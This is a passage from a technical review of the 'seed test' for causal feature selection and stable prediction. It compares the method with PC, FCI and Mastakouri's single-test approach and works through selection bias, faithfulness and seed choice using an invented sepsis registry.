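Each test involves only the candidate, the seed and the outcome. The path $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_i$ is open and the path to a non-causal variable is blocked at $Y$, whether or not the data include the other causes of $Y$. Kuang and colleagues infer that unobserved causes do not affect the test and that the method does not need causal sufficiency, the assumption that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables.

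The inference still holds when two causal variables share a hidden common cause, because this only adds another connection between variables that are already dependent. It fails when a hidden variable $H$ causes both the outcome $Y$ and a non-causal variable $N$. In the graph $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow H \to N$, holding $Y$ fixed opens the path from the seed $C_0$ to $N$, so the test would classify $N$ as causal. The method's assumptions rule this case out, because $H$ would be a cause of $Y$ that is not independent of $N$, but an analyst who never observed $H$ could not check whether they hold.

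Missing causes also make predictions worse, as Kuang and colleagues acknowledge. If $C_1$ were missing from the running example, the seed test would still exclude $N$, but a model based on $C_0$ alone would have an error of 2.0 instead of 1.0. That error would be the same for every value of $s$, but it would change if the distribution of $C_1$ changed. In an environment where the average of $C_1$ is 1 instead of 0, its error would rise to 3.0, while a model that included $C_1$ would still have an error of 1.0.

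### The cost compared with general causal discovery

With $p$ predictors, the algorithm runs about $p$ tests. If one test on $n$ cases takes time $t(n)$, the tests together take time proportional to $t(n)\,p$. Sorting adds a term proportional to $p \log p$, which is usually negligible.

Methods that try to recover the whole causal graph usually need many more tests. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by connecting every pair of variables. For each connected pair, it tests whether the two variables are independent, then whether they are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two neighbours, and so on. When it finds that they are independent, it deletes the connection and records which variables it held fixed.

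PC then uses colliders to work out directions. If $A$ and $B$ are both connected to $Z$ but not to each other, and $Z$ was not among the variables that made them independent, the arrows must be $A \to Z \leftarrow B$. Further rules direct some of the remaining connections without creating cycles or new colliders of this kind.

In the running example, PC finds that $C_0$ and $C_1$ are independent without holding anything fixed, and that each is independent of $N$ given $Y$. From this it orients the edges as $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_1$ and then $Y \to N$. It recovers the complete graph without a seed, but needs at least 17 tests, while the seed method needs two. If nobody had recorded $C_1$, PC would find only the undirected chain $C_0 - Y - N$, and without the seed it could not determine whether $C_0$ or $N$ was the cause.

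The gap widens quickly with more variables. With 100 predictors and one outcome, the seed method needs 99 tests. If PC removed no connections along the way, it would run 5,050 tests with nothing held fixed (one for each pair of variables), about 500,000 with one variable held fixed and about 24 million with two.

Kuang and colleagues say that the computation required by PC and similar methods grows exponentially with the number of variables. This describes the worst case, in which the graph is dense. According to Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, the number of tests grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours any variable has. PC can handle many variables if each has few neighbours, and *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* describes feasible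 computations outside the worst case even when some variables have as many as 30 neighbours.

PC also assumes causal sufficiency. The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) drops that assumption, so it has to test additional conditioning sets, which may include variables that are not neighbours of the pair. According to Averin and colleagues, the computation FCI needs can grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

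A better algorithm could reduce these numbers. Franquesa Monés and colleagues developed one that often needs far fewer tests than PC, but they also proved a lower limit for any algorithm that recovers the graph from conditional independence tests without further assumptions. If $s$ variables are all connected to one another and observational data cannot determine the direction of any of these connections, such an algorithm needs at least $2^s - s - 1$ tests, which is more than a million for $s = 20$. The seed method avoids this limit because it only sorts predictors into two groups instead of recovering the graph, and it relies on assumptions about how the groups are connected.

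Like the seed method, the Grow-Shrink algorithm needs a number of tests proportional to the number of variables. It finds a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to it. But the Markov blanket contains the variable's effects as well as its causes. In the running example it is $C_0$, $C_1$ and $N$, so a model built on it would use $N$ and fail when $s$ changed.

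The seed test also has the advantage of holding only one variable fixed. Tests generally become less able to detect a dependence as more variables are held fixed, and the problem is severe for categorical data. Holding ten yes-or-no variables fixed splits the cases into as many as 1,024 groups, most of which may be almost empty, whereas holding a yes-or-no outcome fixed makes only two.

The dependence between causes given the outcome weakens as the number of causes grows. If the outcome is the sum of $m$ independent causes and a noise term, all with the same variance, the partial correlation of any two causes given the outcome is $-1/m$. A sample correlation of that size reaches a p-value of 0.05 with 17 cases when there are two causes, but takes nearly 390 cases when there are ten. An outcome with many small causes may therefore require a large training set even though the tests take little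 computation.

### A known cause for every candidate

Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing (2019), in *Selecting causal brain features with a single conditional independence test per feature*, had already reduced causal selection to one conditional independence test per variable, but with different prior knowledge. They wanted to find which features of brain activity affect the response $R$, how quickly a person completes an arm movement. For each feature they had two measurements that precede $R$, one from the planning phase, $P$, and one from the start of the movement, $M$. They assumed that a feature's earlier state always affects its later state, so every candidate $M$ has a known cause $P$.

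Their theorem states that $M$ is a direct or indirect cause of $R$ if two conditions hold:

$$M \not\perp R \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \perp R \mid M$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $M$ and $R$ are associated only because they have a common cause $H$, which may be hidden. The graph then contains the path $P \to M \leftarrow H \to R$, in which $M$ is a collider. Holding $M$ fixed opens the path, so under faithfulness $P$ and $R$ would be dependent given $M$, which contradicts the second condition. If $M$ instead causes $R$ and nothing else connects them, the graph is $P \to M \to R$, and holding $M$ fixed blocks the path from $P$ to $R$.

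Both methods rely on the fact that conditioning on a collider can make its causes dependent. In the seed test, the possible collider is the outcome, so dependence indicates that the candidate is a cause. Mastakouri and colleagues instead test whether the candidate is a collider, and reject it if they find dependence.

The algorithm first tests whether $M$ and $R$ are independent and continues only if the p-value is below a threshold, which was 0.05 in the experiments. It then tests $P \perp R \mid M$ and accepts the candidate if the p-value is above a second threshold, 0.25. The number of tests is again proportional to the number of candidates. If $P$ determines $M$ almost completely, however, the conditional test can indicate independence even when a common cause explains the association, so $P$ and $M$ should not be measured too close together in time.

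The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a variable to be a cause, so the algorithm can miss many causes. In simulations with 800 samples, false positives averaged about 2 per cent of all candidates over four settings. False negatives ranged from 31.5 per cent of candidates in small, sparse graphs to 80.8 per cent in large, dense ones. These figures count indirect causes as causes, so an algorithm that found only direct causes would also score badly. Mastakouri and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a false cause more harmful than a missed one. In recordings from 21 healthy people, the algorithm found causes in 17. The frequency bands of these causes fit earlier research on movement, but the true causes were not known, so the findings could not be checked against them.

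The two methods fail in different circumstances. The test of Mastakouri and colleagues can reject a variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, which the seed test would wrongly accept. On the other hand, it does not allow for sample selection. Suppose that patients' home addresses determine their ward in the invented hospital. In the registry, the ward is associated with sepsis, and the address adds no information about sepsis once the ward is known, as the path shows:

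$$\text{address} \to \text{ward} \to S \leftarrow \text{sepsis}$$

Both conditions of the theorem hold, so the algorithm would accept the ward as a cause of sepsis. The seed test rejects it.

Kuang and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because their data did not include a known cause for every candidate. Such a cause is easier to find in repeated measurements, where a variable's previous value can serve as the cause of its current value. Mastakouri and colleagues extended their approach to such data in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (2020). This version needs two conditional tests per candidate, and each test also holds fixed the outcome's previous value and one value from each other series connected to the outcome.

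## What must be true for the seed test to work

The theorem behind the seed test has three stated assumptions, and the half about causes also requires faithfulness. One assumption is that the seed is a cause. The analyst has to supply this from their own knowledge, and if the seed is wrong, the test no longer separates causal from spurious variables. The other assumptions concern how the data arose. If they fail, the test may keep or remove the wrong variables, or it may choose the right ones and still produce a model that predicts badly under other distributions.

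### Invariance when some causes are unrecorded

The invariance assumption concerns the distribution of the outcome given all of its direct causes, and few datasets contain all of them. Let $C_s$ be the recorded causes and $U$ the unrecorded ones. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write the distribution that an analyst can estimate in environment $e$ as an average over the unrecorded causes:

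$$P_e(Y \mid C_s) = \int P(Y \mid C_s, U)\, P_e(U \mid C_s)\, dU$$

The first factor in the integral is the mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the unrecorded causes among cases with given values of the recorded ones, and it can differ between environments. If it does, $P_e(Y \mid C_s)$ usually changes too.

*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) illustrates this with a hidden cause whose average changes over time, which moves every prediction by the same amount. A change in the correlation between the causes instead changes the best coefficient on the seed. Suppose nobody recorded $C_1$ in the running example, $Y = C_0 + C_1 + e$, and its correlation with the seed, $C_0$, is 0.5 in training. The best prediction from the seed alone is $1.5\,C_0$, because the seed also stands in for part of $C_1$,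 and the mean squared error is 1.75. In an environment where the correlation is −0.5, the best prediction would be $0.5\,C_0$. The trained model still predicts $1.5\,C_0$, and its error rises to 2.75.

The seed test would still remove $N$ in both environments, so a correct choice among the recorded variables does not guarantee a stable prediction.

Christiansen and Peters point out that when all the training data come from one distribution, every set of predictors passes a check for invariance, because there is no other distribution to compare. Data from a second hospital would allow a comparison, but a difference between the hospitals could come from a changed mechanism, an unrecorded cause or selection.

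Christiansen and Peters prove that for any set of predictors, causal or not, one can construct a hidden variable that makes their relation to the outcome invariant. They therefore assume that the hidden cause takes only a few values, such as two unrecorded subtypes of a disease. With two subtypes, the outcome given the recorded causes follows a mixture of two fixed distributions, and only the proportions vary between environments. An analyst with data from several environments can test this weaker condition, called h-invariance. This test helps find causes, but a prediction from the recorded causes still changes with the proportions.

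### Selection also changes the causal relation

In the graph that the method assumes, $C \to Y \to S \leftarrow N$, a case's chance of entering the data depends on its outcome and on some non-causal variables. Averaging over the non-causal variables, which are independent of the causes and the outcome in the population, leaves a chance $g(y)$ that depends on the outcome alone. Bayes' rule then gives the relation between causes and outcome in the selected data:

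$$P(y \mid c, S=1) = \frac{g(y)\,P(y \mid c)}{\sum_{y'} g(y')\,P(y' \mid c)}$$

Selection multiplies $P(y \mid c)$ by a function of $y$ and rescales the result to sum to one. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) derives this for a binary outcome that is the only influence on selection. Kuang and his co-authors do not include the averaging step that extends this result to selection on non-causal variables.

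Bareinboim and colleagues also explain the change graphically. The outcome is a collider between its recorded causes and its noise term, and selection is a descendant of the outcome. Looking only at selected cases therefore makes the causes and the noise dependent, which distorts any model fitted to those cases.

In the invented sepsis registry, $g$ is 1 for patients with sepsis and one half for the others, which is why the registry doubled the odds of sepsis. With a numerical outcome, selection can change the weights themselves. Suppose a case in the running example enters the training data with probability $e^{-y^2/2}$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant. A case with an outcome of 0 always enters, and one with an outcome of 2 enters 14 per cent of the time. Multiplying the normal distribution of $Y$ given its causes by this probability, and rescaling, gives another normal distribution,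 with mean $\tfrac{1}{2}(C_0 + C_1)$ and variance $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A regression on exactly the right variables would learn half of each true weight. Its error would be 0.5 in the training data and 1.5 in the full population, where the true weights would have an error of 1.0.

The seed test gives the same answer on these data as before. Given the outcome, selection is independent of the causes, so $P(c_0, c_1 \mid y, S=1) = P(c_0, c_1 \mid y)$ and the partial correlation between the two causes is still −0.5.

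In their published simulations, Kuang and colleagues create environments by selecting on the outcome and one non-causal variable. $P(Y \mid C)$ is stable before selection but varies with the strength of the selection in the data given to the models, although they describe it as stable across the environments.

More data of the same kind cannot undo the distortion. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that selected data determine $P(y \mid x)$ in the population if and only if selection is independent of the outcome given the predictors $x$. An arrow from the outcome to selection rules out this independence. They add that selection bias can be detected from the data only in a few special cases.

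*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) is about cases where recovery requires external unbiased data. For the registry, knowing the hospital's overall sepsis rate would be enough. The odds of sepsis are 100 to 450 in the registry. If the overall rate is 10 per cent, the odds among all patients are 100 to 900, so selection has doubled them. Halving the model's predicted odds corrects for this, and the predicted risk for patients with a weakened immune system falls from 40 per cent to the true 25 per cent.

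### Independence and the paths that matter

The proof does not need the full assumption that $C \perp N$. As the running example showed, it is enough that holding the outcome fixed blocks every open path between a non-causal variable and the seed. A short derivation, which is not in the papers on the method, separates what this requires of selection from what it requires of the population:

$$P(c_0 \mid y, n, S=1) = P(c_0 \mid y, n) = P(c_0 \mid y)$$

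The first equality holds if selection depends only on the outcome and the non-causal variables. The second holds if, in the population, the non-causal variables are independent of the seed given the outcome. If both hold, the seed test removes every non-causal variable.

The table applies d-separation to eight kinds of candidate. "Kept" means the candidate depends on the seed given the outcome, assuming faithfulness. The theorem of Kuang et al. covers the first two rows, and the others are worked out here from the same rules.

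| Candidate | Path to the seed | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another cause of the outcome | $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_1$ | Kept | Yes |
| Variable tied to the outcome by selection | $C_0 \to Y \to S \leftarrow N$ | Removed | Yes |
| Pure effect of the outcome | $C_0 \to Y \to N$ | Removed | Yes |
| Parent of the seed (a cause of it) with no direct effect on the outcome | $N \to C_0$ | Kept | No |
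| Effect of the seed | $C_0 \to N$ | Kept | No |
| Effect of another cause | $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_1 \to N$ | Kept | No |
| Variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome | $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow H \to N$ | Kept | No |
| Spurious variable when selection also depends on a cause | $C_0 \to S \leftarrow N$ | Kept | No |

These mistakes differ in how much harm they do. An effect of the seed adds nothing to a linear model that already contains the seed, as long as the outcome is linear in its causes, but it can displace a real cause. If we add a variable $L = C_0 + h'$ to the running example, where $h'$ is independent noise with variance 1, its partial correlation with the seed given the outcome is 0.63. This is larger in magnitude than the −0.5 of the real cause $C_1$. An analyst who kept two variables would therefore keep the seed and $L$, drop $C_1$, and have an error of 2.0 instead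 of 1.0.

The last row is more dangerous because the variable that the test keeps in this case is unstable. Suppose the wards outside the research project report a patient only if the patient has both sepsis and a weakened immune system, so that they contribute 30 records. Among the registry's patients with sepsis, 60 per cent of those on the research ward have a weakened immune system, compared with all of those from the other wards. The ward therefore depends on the seed given the outcome, and the test keeps it. The result would be similar if selection depended on a different cause $C_1$, because the path $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_1 \to S \leftarrow N$ is also open when the outcome and selection are fixed.

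### Cats, grass and the direction of the arrows

The seed test relies on the causal arrows pointing from the features to the label. In recognising cats, for example, ears and whiskers count as causal variables and grass does not, so the arrows would run from ears and whiskers to the label "cat". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* that some researchers treat the image as an effect of the label, while others treat the label as an effect of the image.

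If being a cat produces the ears and whiskers, the graph is $\text{ears} \leftarrow Y \to \text{whiskers}$. Holding the label fixed blocks this path, so with ears as the seed, the test removes whiskers. It also removes grass, because selection connects grass to the label. Every hypothesis of independence is then true, so the ranking by p-value is arbitrary, and grass is as likely as whiskers to come second.

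The test can fail even if the label is treated as an annotator's judgement, which the visible features do cause. Suppose that ears and whiskers vary independently among cats and among other animals, and that annotators are always right. The label then matches whether the animal is a cat, so ears and whiskers are independent given the label, whether the features cause the label or the reverse. The data are identical in the two cases, so no test on them could tell the cases apart.

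In real photographs, ears and whiskers would probably remain dependent on each other among cats, because a cat that faces the camera shows both. The test would then keep whiskers only because of the camera angle. It might also keep a background feature that depends on how the photographer framed the picture.

The same question arises whenever the predictors are signs of a condition. Fever and cough are effects of influenza, and a test that uses fever as the seed may discard cough even if cough is just as informative everywhere. One of the real datasets Kuang and his co-authors use consists largely of voice measurements from people with Parkinson's disease, with a clinician's score of their motor symptoms as the outcome. The voice is unlikely to cause that score; more plausibly, the disease affects both. The method is better suited to predictors that come before the outcome, such as risk factors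 measured on admission.

### Why a selected sample cannot test independence

Correlation in the training data is not a reliable test of the assumption $C \perp N$, because selection on the outcome can correlate the variables even if the assumption holds. In the registry, the ward is associated with a weakened immune system, although in the hospital as a whole 24 per cent of patients on each kind of ward have one. An analyst with only the registry would wrongly reject independence. Selection can also offset a correlation that exists in the population, which could lead an analyst to wrongly accept independence.

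Holding the outcome fixed removes the distortion, but testing whether a candidate depends on the seed given the outcome is the seed test itself. A candidate that shows this dependence may be a cause, or it may be a non-causal variable that violates the assumption, so the test cannot provide evidence for the assumption needed to interpret it.

A complete list of admissions would be more useful, even without outcomes, because it would show the equal 24 per cent figures. The analyst would still need at least one variable known from other evidence to be non-causal. A correlation between the seed and a variable of unknown status proves little, since causes may be correlated with each other.

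### The 2022 revision

The revised paper weakens the theorem instead of defending full independence. It divides the non-causal variables into two groups. Linked non-causal variables have no direct effect on the outcome but may have causal links to its causes. Isolated non-causal variables have no direct effect on the outcome and no causal link to either the causes or the linked variables. The revised theorem states that, for every other cause $C_i$ and every isolated variable $I_k$,

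$$C_i \not\perp C_0 \mid Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad I_k \perp C_0 \mid Y$$

It does not cover linked variables. Independence is no longer listed as an assumption because it is now part of the definition of "isolated", but a later passage in the same paper still describes the method as relying on independence between causal and non-causal features.

The table implies that, under faithfulness, any non-causal variable with a direct causal link to a cause (a linked variable) depends on the seed given the outcome, so the test keeps it. A variable with this dependence may therefore be a cause or a linked variable, and the 2020 conclusion that dependence identifies a cause no longer holds. The test removes only one class of non-causal variables. If the model contains every cause and has the right form, the remaining linked variables should do little harm. If some causes are missing, the linked variables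 can act as proxies for them, which can improve or worsen prediction.

Selection must also not depend on the linked variables. Suppose that the hospital tends to put patients with weakened immune systems in single rooms, which have no effect on sepsis, and that the other wards report only the sepsis patients in single rooms. The graph then contains the path

$$C_0 \to \text{single room} \to S \leftarrow \text{ward}$$

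Holding the outcome fixed does not block this path, so the test would keep the ward even though the ward is isolated. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails in this situation, but report that their method still beat the alternatives by a smaller margin when they simulated it.

They defend the condition as a trade-off, because without it a method would have to recover the whole causal graph. They cite brain stimulation research by Mastakouri and colleagues as a realistic case where prior knowledge may establish the independence. This support is fairly weak, because the main assumption of Mastakouri and colleagues' method is different, namely that every candidate has a known cause. They are more candid about confounding in the revised paper, where they say that the theorem covers only spurious correlations that selection creates between isolated variables and the outcome,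 and leave other spurious correlations to future work.

### Whether learned features can supply the independence

In 2020, Kuang and colleagues suggested transforming the data first as another way to satisfy the independence assumption. One option is disentangled representation learning, which trains a model to describe each case with features that capture separate factors of variation. The other is an orthogonal transform, which turns correlated variables into uncorrelated ones. They left both ideas to future work.

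Orthogonal transforms can make the test worse. In the running example, $N$ has a correlation of 0.5 with the seed in training, and the test correctly removes $N$. Subtracting the part of $N$ that the seed explains leaves $N' = N - C_0$, which is uncorrelated with the seed. But $N' = Y - C_0 + h$, so at any fixed value of the outcome, a higher seed means a lower $N'$. The transform has introduced a dependence on the seed that $N$ did not have once the outcome was known. The partial correlation is now −0.63, and the test ranks $N'$ above the real cause $C_1$, even though $N'$ is still unstable because it contains $N$.

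The assumption is about the population, but the transform is applied to the training data. If selection has made causal and non-causal variables correlated in the training data, features that are independent in that data cannot be the original variables.

Learned representations have a similar problem. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2021) that deep models are sensitive to out-of-distribution examples largely because their representations mix the factor that causes the output with other factors correlated with it in the training domain. They propose a model that represents the factors separately and can learn from a single domain.

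Chen and colleagues tested the independence idea more directly. Their network has one branch for features of the object and another for features of the domain, such as the style of a picture, and a penalty during training pushes the two sets of features towards independence. Plots of the learned features showed less information about the domain than after ordinary training. But Chen and colleagues warn that independence alone may not be enough to identify the causal features, because several sets of features can be consistent with the same images, labels and domains.

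They therefore add a second requirement, that an object's causal features be the same in every domain. To approximate this, they alter the style of each training image and treat the results as the same object in different domains. The researcher must then decide in advance that style is non-causal. Their training data also come from several labelled domains, whereas stable prediction starts from one.

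Recent work does not suggest the matter is settled. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that invariance learning struggles to isolate features that are highly mixed inside deep networks. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, write that features can be invariant across domains without being causally effective for prediction. Some of the researchers behind the seed method have since tried another approach. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization With Causal Feature Separation*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2024) look for the largest group of mutually connected variables in a learned causal graph, and guarantee that either this group or the remaining variables are exactly the causes.

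Even with a perfect separation, the seed test would still lack a seed, meaning a variable already known to be causal. An analyst may know that income affects crime, but usually doesn't know what the 37th feature in a neural network affects.

### Faithfulness and causes that cancel out

The claim that other causes depend on the seed requires faithfulness, which Kuang and colleagues do not mention in either version of the theorem. Mastakouri and colleagues state that their method needs a form of faithfulness, though a weaker one than earlier methods need.

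Cancellation is easiest to see with two causes of equal strength. Let $Y = C_0 + C_1 + e$, where the causes have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Each cause then has a correlation of $(1+\rho)/\sqrt{2+2\rho+\sigma^2}$ with the outcome. The partial correlation between the causes is zero when $\rho$ equals the square of this number, which simplifies to

$$\rho^2 + \sigma^2\rho - 1 = 0$$

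With a noise variance of 1, the positive solution is $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2 \approx 0.618$. At this correlation, the test misses $C_1$ in the running example. This calculation and those that follow are not in the papers on the seed method.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is enough to hide a cause in a dataset of ordinary size. The last column shows how many cases a sample partial correlation of the given size needs to reach a p-value of 0.05 in Fisher's Z test:

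| Correlation between the causes | Partial correlation given the outcome | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 17 |
| 0.3 | −0.32 | 40 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | 190 |
| 0.6 | −0.02 | About 6,500 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 245 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 39 |

The critical correlation falls as the outcome becomes noisier, from 0.95 at a noise variance of 0.1 to 0.24 at a variance of 4 and 0.10 at a variance of 10. In medicine, factors that raise the chance of the same illness often occur together, and outcomes are usually noisy, so a modest correlation between two such factors could hide one of them.

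A yes-or-no outcome can hide causes even when they are completely independent. Suppose that two independent causes $A$ and $B$ multiply each other's effect on the risk, so that $P(Y=1 \mid a,b) = f(a)\,g(b)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. Among the cases with $Y=1$,

$$P(a,b \mid Y=1) \propto P(a)f(a)\cdot P(b)g(b)$$

This is a product of one term in $a$ and one in $b$, so the causes remain independent after conditioning on the collider.

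Suppose 4,000 patients are divided equally among the four combinations of two yes-or-no causes, $A$ and $B$. The risk of illness is 10 per cent with neither cause, 20 per cent with only one and 40 per cent with both, so the four groups contain 100, 200, 200 and 400 ill patients. Two thirds of the ill patients with $A$ also have $B$, and so do two thirds of those without $A$. Among the healthy patients, 43 per cent of those with $A$ have $B$, compared with 47 per cent of those without $A$. This small difference is the only evidence that $B$ is a cause.

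For a rare illness, even that evidence nearly disappears. If the risks are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, the two percentages among healthy patients differ by only 0.025 points, and it would take about 60 million patients for a difference that small to reach a p-value of 0.05. Logistic regression without interaction terms, the standard model for such outcomes, behaves in nearly the same way, because the odds are a product of one factor per cause, and odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small. The seed test may therefore have very little power for rare outcomes, however strong the causes are.

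If two correlated causes happen to cancel, testing the candidate against a second known cause will often show that the candidate is a cause, since the second one is unlikely to have exactly the correlation and strength needed to cancel as well. A second seed would not help when the outcome is rare and the risks multiply, because every pair of independent causes is then nearly independent given the outcome.

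## Choosing the seed, the independence test and the cut-off

To run the seed test, an analyst has to choose a seed, a conditional independence test and a rule for how many variables to keep. The seed matters most, because a wrong one can make the method keep the spurious variables and discard the causes.

### What happens when the seed is not a cause

Suppose that the invented hospital's registry now follows a different rule. It records every patient with sepsis, but leaves out patients without sepsis who arrived at night on wards outside the research project. Ward and time of arrival are unrelated to each other and to sepsis, and each splits the patients in half. The registry's patients without sepsis then look like this:

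| Patients without sepsis | Research ward | Other wards |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by day | 225 | 225 |
| Arrived at night | 225 | 0 |
| Weakened immune system | 90 of 450 (20%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |

An analyst who mistakes the ward for a cause and uses it as the seed will keep a spurious variable and reject a real cause. Among patients without sepsis, half of those on the research ward arrived by day, compared with all of those on the other wards. Time of arrival therefore depends on the seed given the outcome, so the test keeps it. A weakened immune system does cause sepsis, but the test rejects it because it is equally common on both kinds of ward, both among patients with sepsis and among patients without it.

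The inversion happens because selection is a collider between the two non-causal variables, $\text{ward} \to S \leftarrow \text{arrival}$, and holding the outcome fixed does not block this path. Other wrong seeds do less damage. The table applies d-separation to five kinds of seed, assuming faithfulness and selection that depends only on the outcome and isolated non-causal variables:

| What the seed really is | Other causes | Other variables that affect selection |
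|---|---|---|
| A cause of the outcome | Kept | Removed |
| An effect of a cause | Kept | Removed |
| A variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome | Kept | Removed |
| A pure effect of the outcome | Removed | Removed |
| A variable that affects selection | Removed | Kept |

An effect of a cause also works as a seed, but a weaker one. In the running example, $Y = C_0 + C_1 + e$, replacing the seed $C_0$ with its noisy copy $L = C_0 + h'$ changes the partial correlation with $C_1$ from −0.5 to −0.32. A seed that shares a hidden cause with the outcome also sorts the other variables correctly, but it may be unstable, and the seed always stays in the model. If the seed is a pure effect of the outcome, such as $N$, the test detects no dependence.

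### Where a seed can come from

Kuang and colleagues suggest choosing the seed using prior knowledge or an estimated causal effect. Their example of prior knowledge is that income is a cause of the crime rate. To make such a claim, an analyst needs to rule out other explanations for the association. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) cite Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or they share a common cause. In a selected dataset, the selection could also explain the association.

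Time order can rule out the outcome as a cause of the seed. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* about predicting hard disk failures from earlier measurements, which a later failure cannot have affected. But time order does not rule out a common cause, and recorded times can mislead. For example, a doctor may order an antibiotic in response to an infection before a diagnosis of sepsis is recorded.

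An experiment gives stronger evidence. If researchers set a variable at random, neither the outcome nor a common cause can have influenced it, so any resulting difference in the outcome is an effect of that variable. The experiment need not involve the training data. An analyst could take the seed from a published trial and run the seed test on ordinary hospital records, provided that the effect also exists among those patients. However, many candidates, such as age, cannot be randomised, and others would be too expensive or unethical to randomise.

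A trial usually shows that a variable has an effect, but not whether the effect is direct. Weichwald and colleagues point out that this distinction depends on which variables the data include. If a drug lowers the risk of stroke only by lowering blood pressure, it is a direct cause when the dataset omits blood pressure and an indirect one otherwise. An indirect cause still works as a seed because its path to the other causes passes through the outcome, as a direct cause's path does.

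In their experiments, Kuang and colleagues used an estimated causal effect to choose the seed. Their estimator comes from research on treatment effects, which aims to compare cases that differ in one predictor but are alike in the others. Kuang and colleagues say that such estimators focus on binary predictors and require data on every cause. Choosing the seed this way therefore gives up one of the method's main advantages, which is that it does not need every cause to be recorded. In their simulations, an estimator of this kind ranked the unstable variable between second and fourth on average, close to the position from which a seed would be taken. They do not report how often the chosen seed was non-causal.

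Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, offer an estimator that also handles continuous predictors. For each predictor $X_j$, it takes these steps:

1. Predict $X_j$ from all the other predictors, and keep the residual (the part that the prediction misses).
2. Predict the outcome from the same predictors, and keep the residual.
3. Test whether the average product of the two residuals differs from zero.

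The average product is $\theta_j$ times the variance of $X_j$'s residual if $X_j$ is a cause with weight $\theta_j$, and zero otherwise. The method assumes that the causes act linearly on the outcome, that the outcome affects none of the predictors and that no hidden variable confounds the outcome. It doesn't require faithfulness or a seed.

The running example violates the second of these assumptions, since $N$ is an effect of the outcome. The average product is 1 for $N$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$ for each cause. Dividing by the residuals' standard deviations gives correlations of 0.71 for $N$ and 0.5 for each cause, so $N$ would become the seed on either scale. Selection on the outcome creates a similar problem, because it makes the outcome's noise depend on the predictors. Estimated effects are therefore least reliable in the kind of data the seed test is meant for. It is safer to use them to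 choose among variables that are already plausible causes than to search through every predictor.

### Why a strong seed is better

Suppose that the seed and another cause are independent of each other and explain shares $r_0^2$ and $r_i^2$ of the outcome's variance. Their correlations with the outcome are then $r_0$ and $r_i$, if both effects are positive, and the correlation between them is zero. Substituting these values into the formula for the partial correlation gives

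$$\rho_{0i\cdot Y} = \frac{-r_0 r_i}{\sqrt{(1-r_0^2)(1-r_i^2)}} = -\frac{r_0}{\sqrt{1-r_0^2}}\cdot\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{1-r_i^2}}$$

The analyst can influence only the factor that contains $r_0$, and this factor grows with the seed's share of the variance. The table shows the result for a cause that explains 10 per cent of the variance. The last column gives the number of cases that Fisher's Z test needs to detect the dependence 80 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level.

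| Share explained by the seed | Partial correlation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.08 | 1,340 |
| 10% | −0.11 | 635 |
| 20% | −0.17 | 280 |
| 40% | −0.27 | 105 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 46 |

Replacing a seed that explains 5 per cent of the variance with one that explains 40 per cent raises power as much as collecting nearly thirteen times the data. This is a reason to prefer the strongest of several known causes, but not to prefer the variable with the strongest correlation, which is $N$ in the running example.

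### Choosing an independence test

According to Averin and colleagues, Fisher's Z test of the partial correlation is the fastest test in common use and the default in most software for continuous data. It is reliable when the variables are jointly normal, but it can miss causes that act together in a non-linear way. Suppose $Y = C_0 C_1 + e$, where both causes are independent with mean zero. When $Y$ is high, the causes tend to have the same sign, and when $Y$ is low, they tend to have opposite signs. These patterns cancel on average, so the partial correlation is zero at any sample size, even though the causes depend on each other given $Y$. Rank correlations work better for curved relationships that always rise or always fall, but they would not help here.

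For categorical data, the standard choice is the $G^2$ test, which compares the number of cases in each combination of categories with the number expected under conditional independence. Let $n_{xcy}$ be the number of cases with value $x$ of the candidate, $c$ of the seed and $y$ of the outcome, with a dot marking a sum over all values. Then

$$G^2 = 2\sum_{x,c,y} n_{xcy}\,\ln\frac{n_{xcy}\;n_{\cdot\cdot y}}{n_{x\cdot y}\;n_{\cdot cy}}$$

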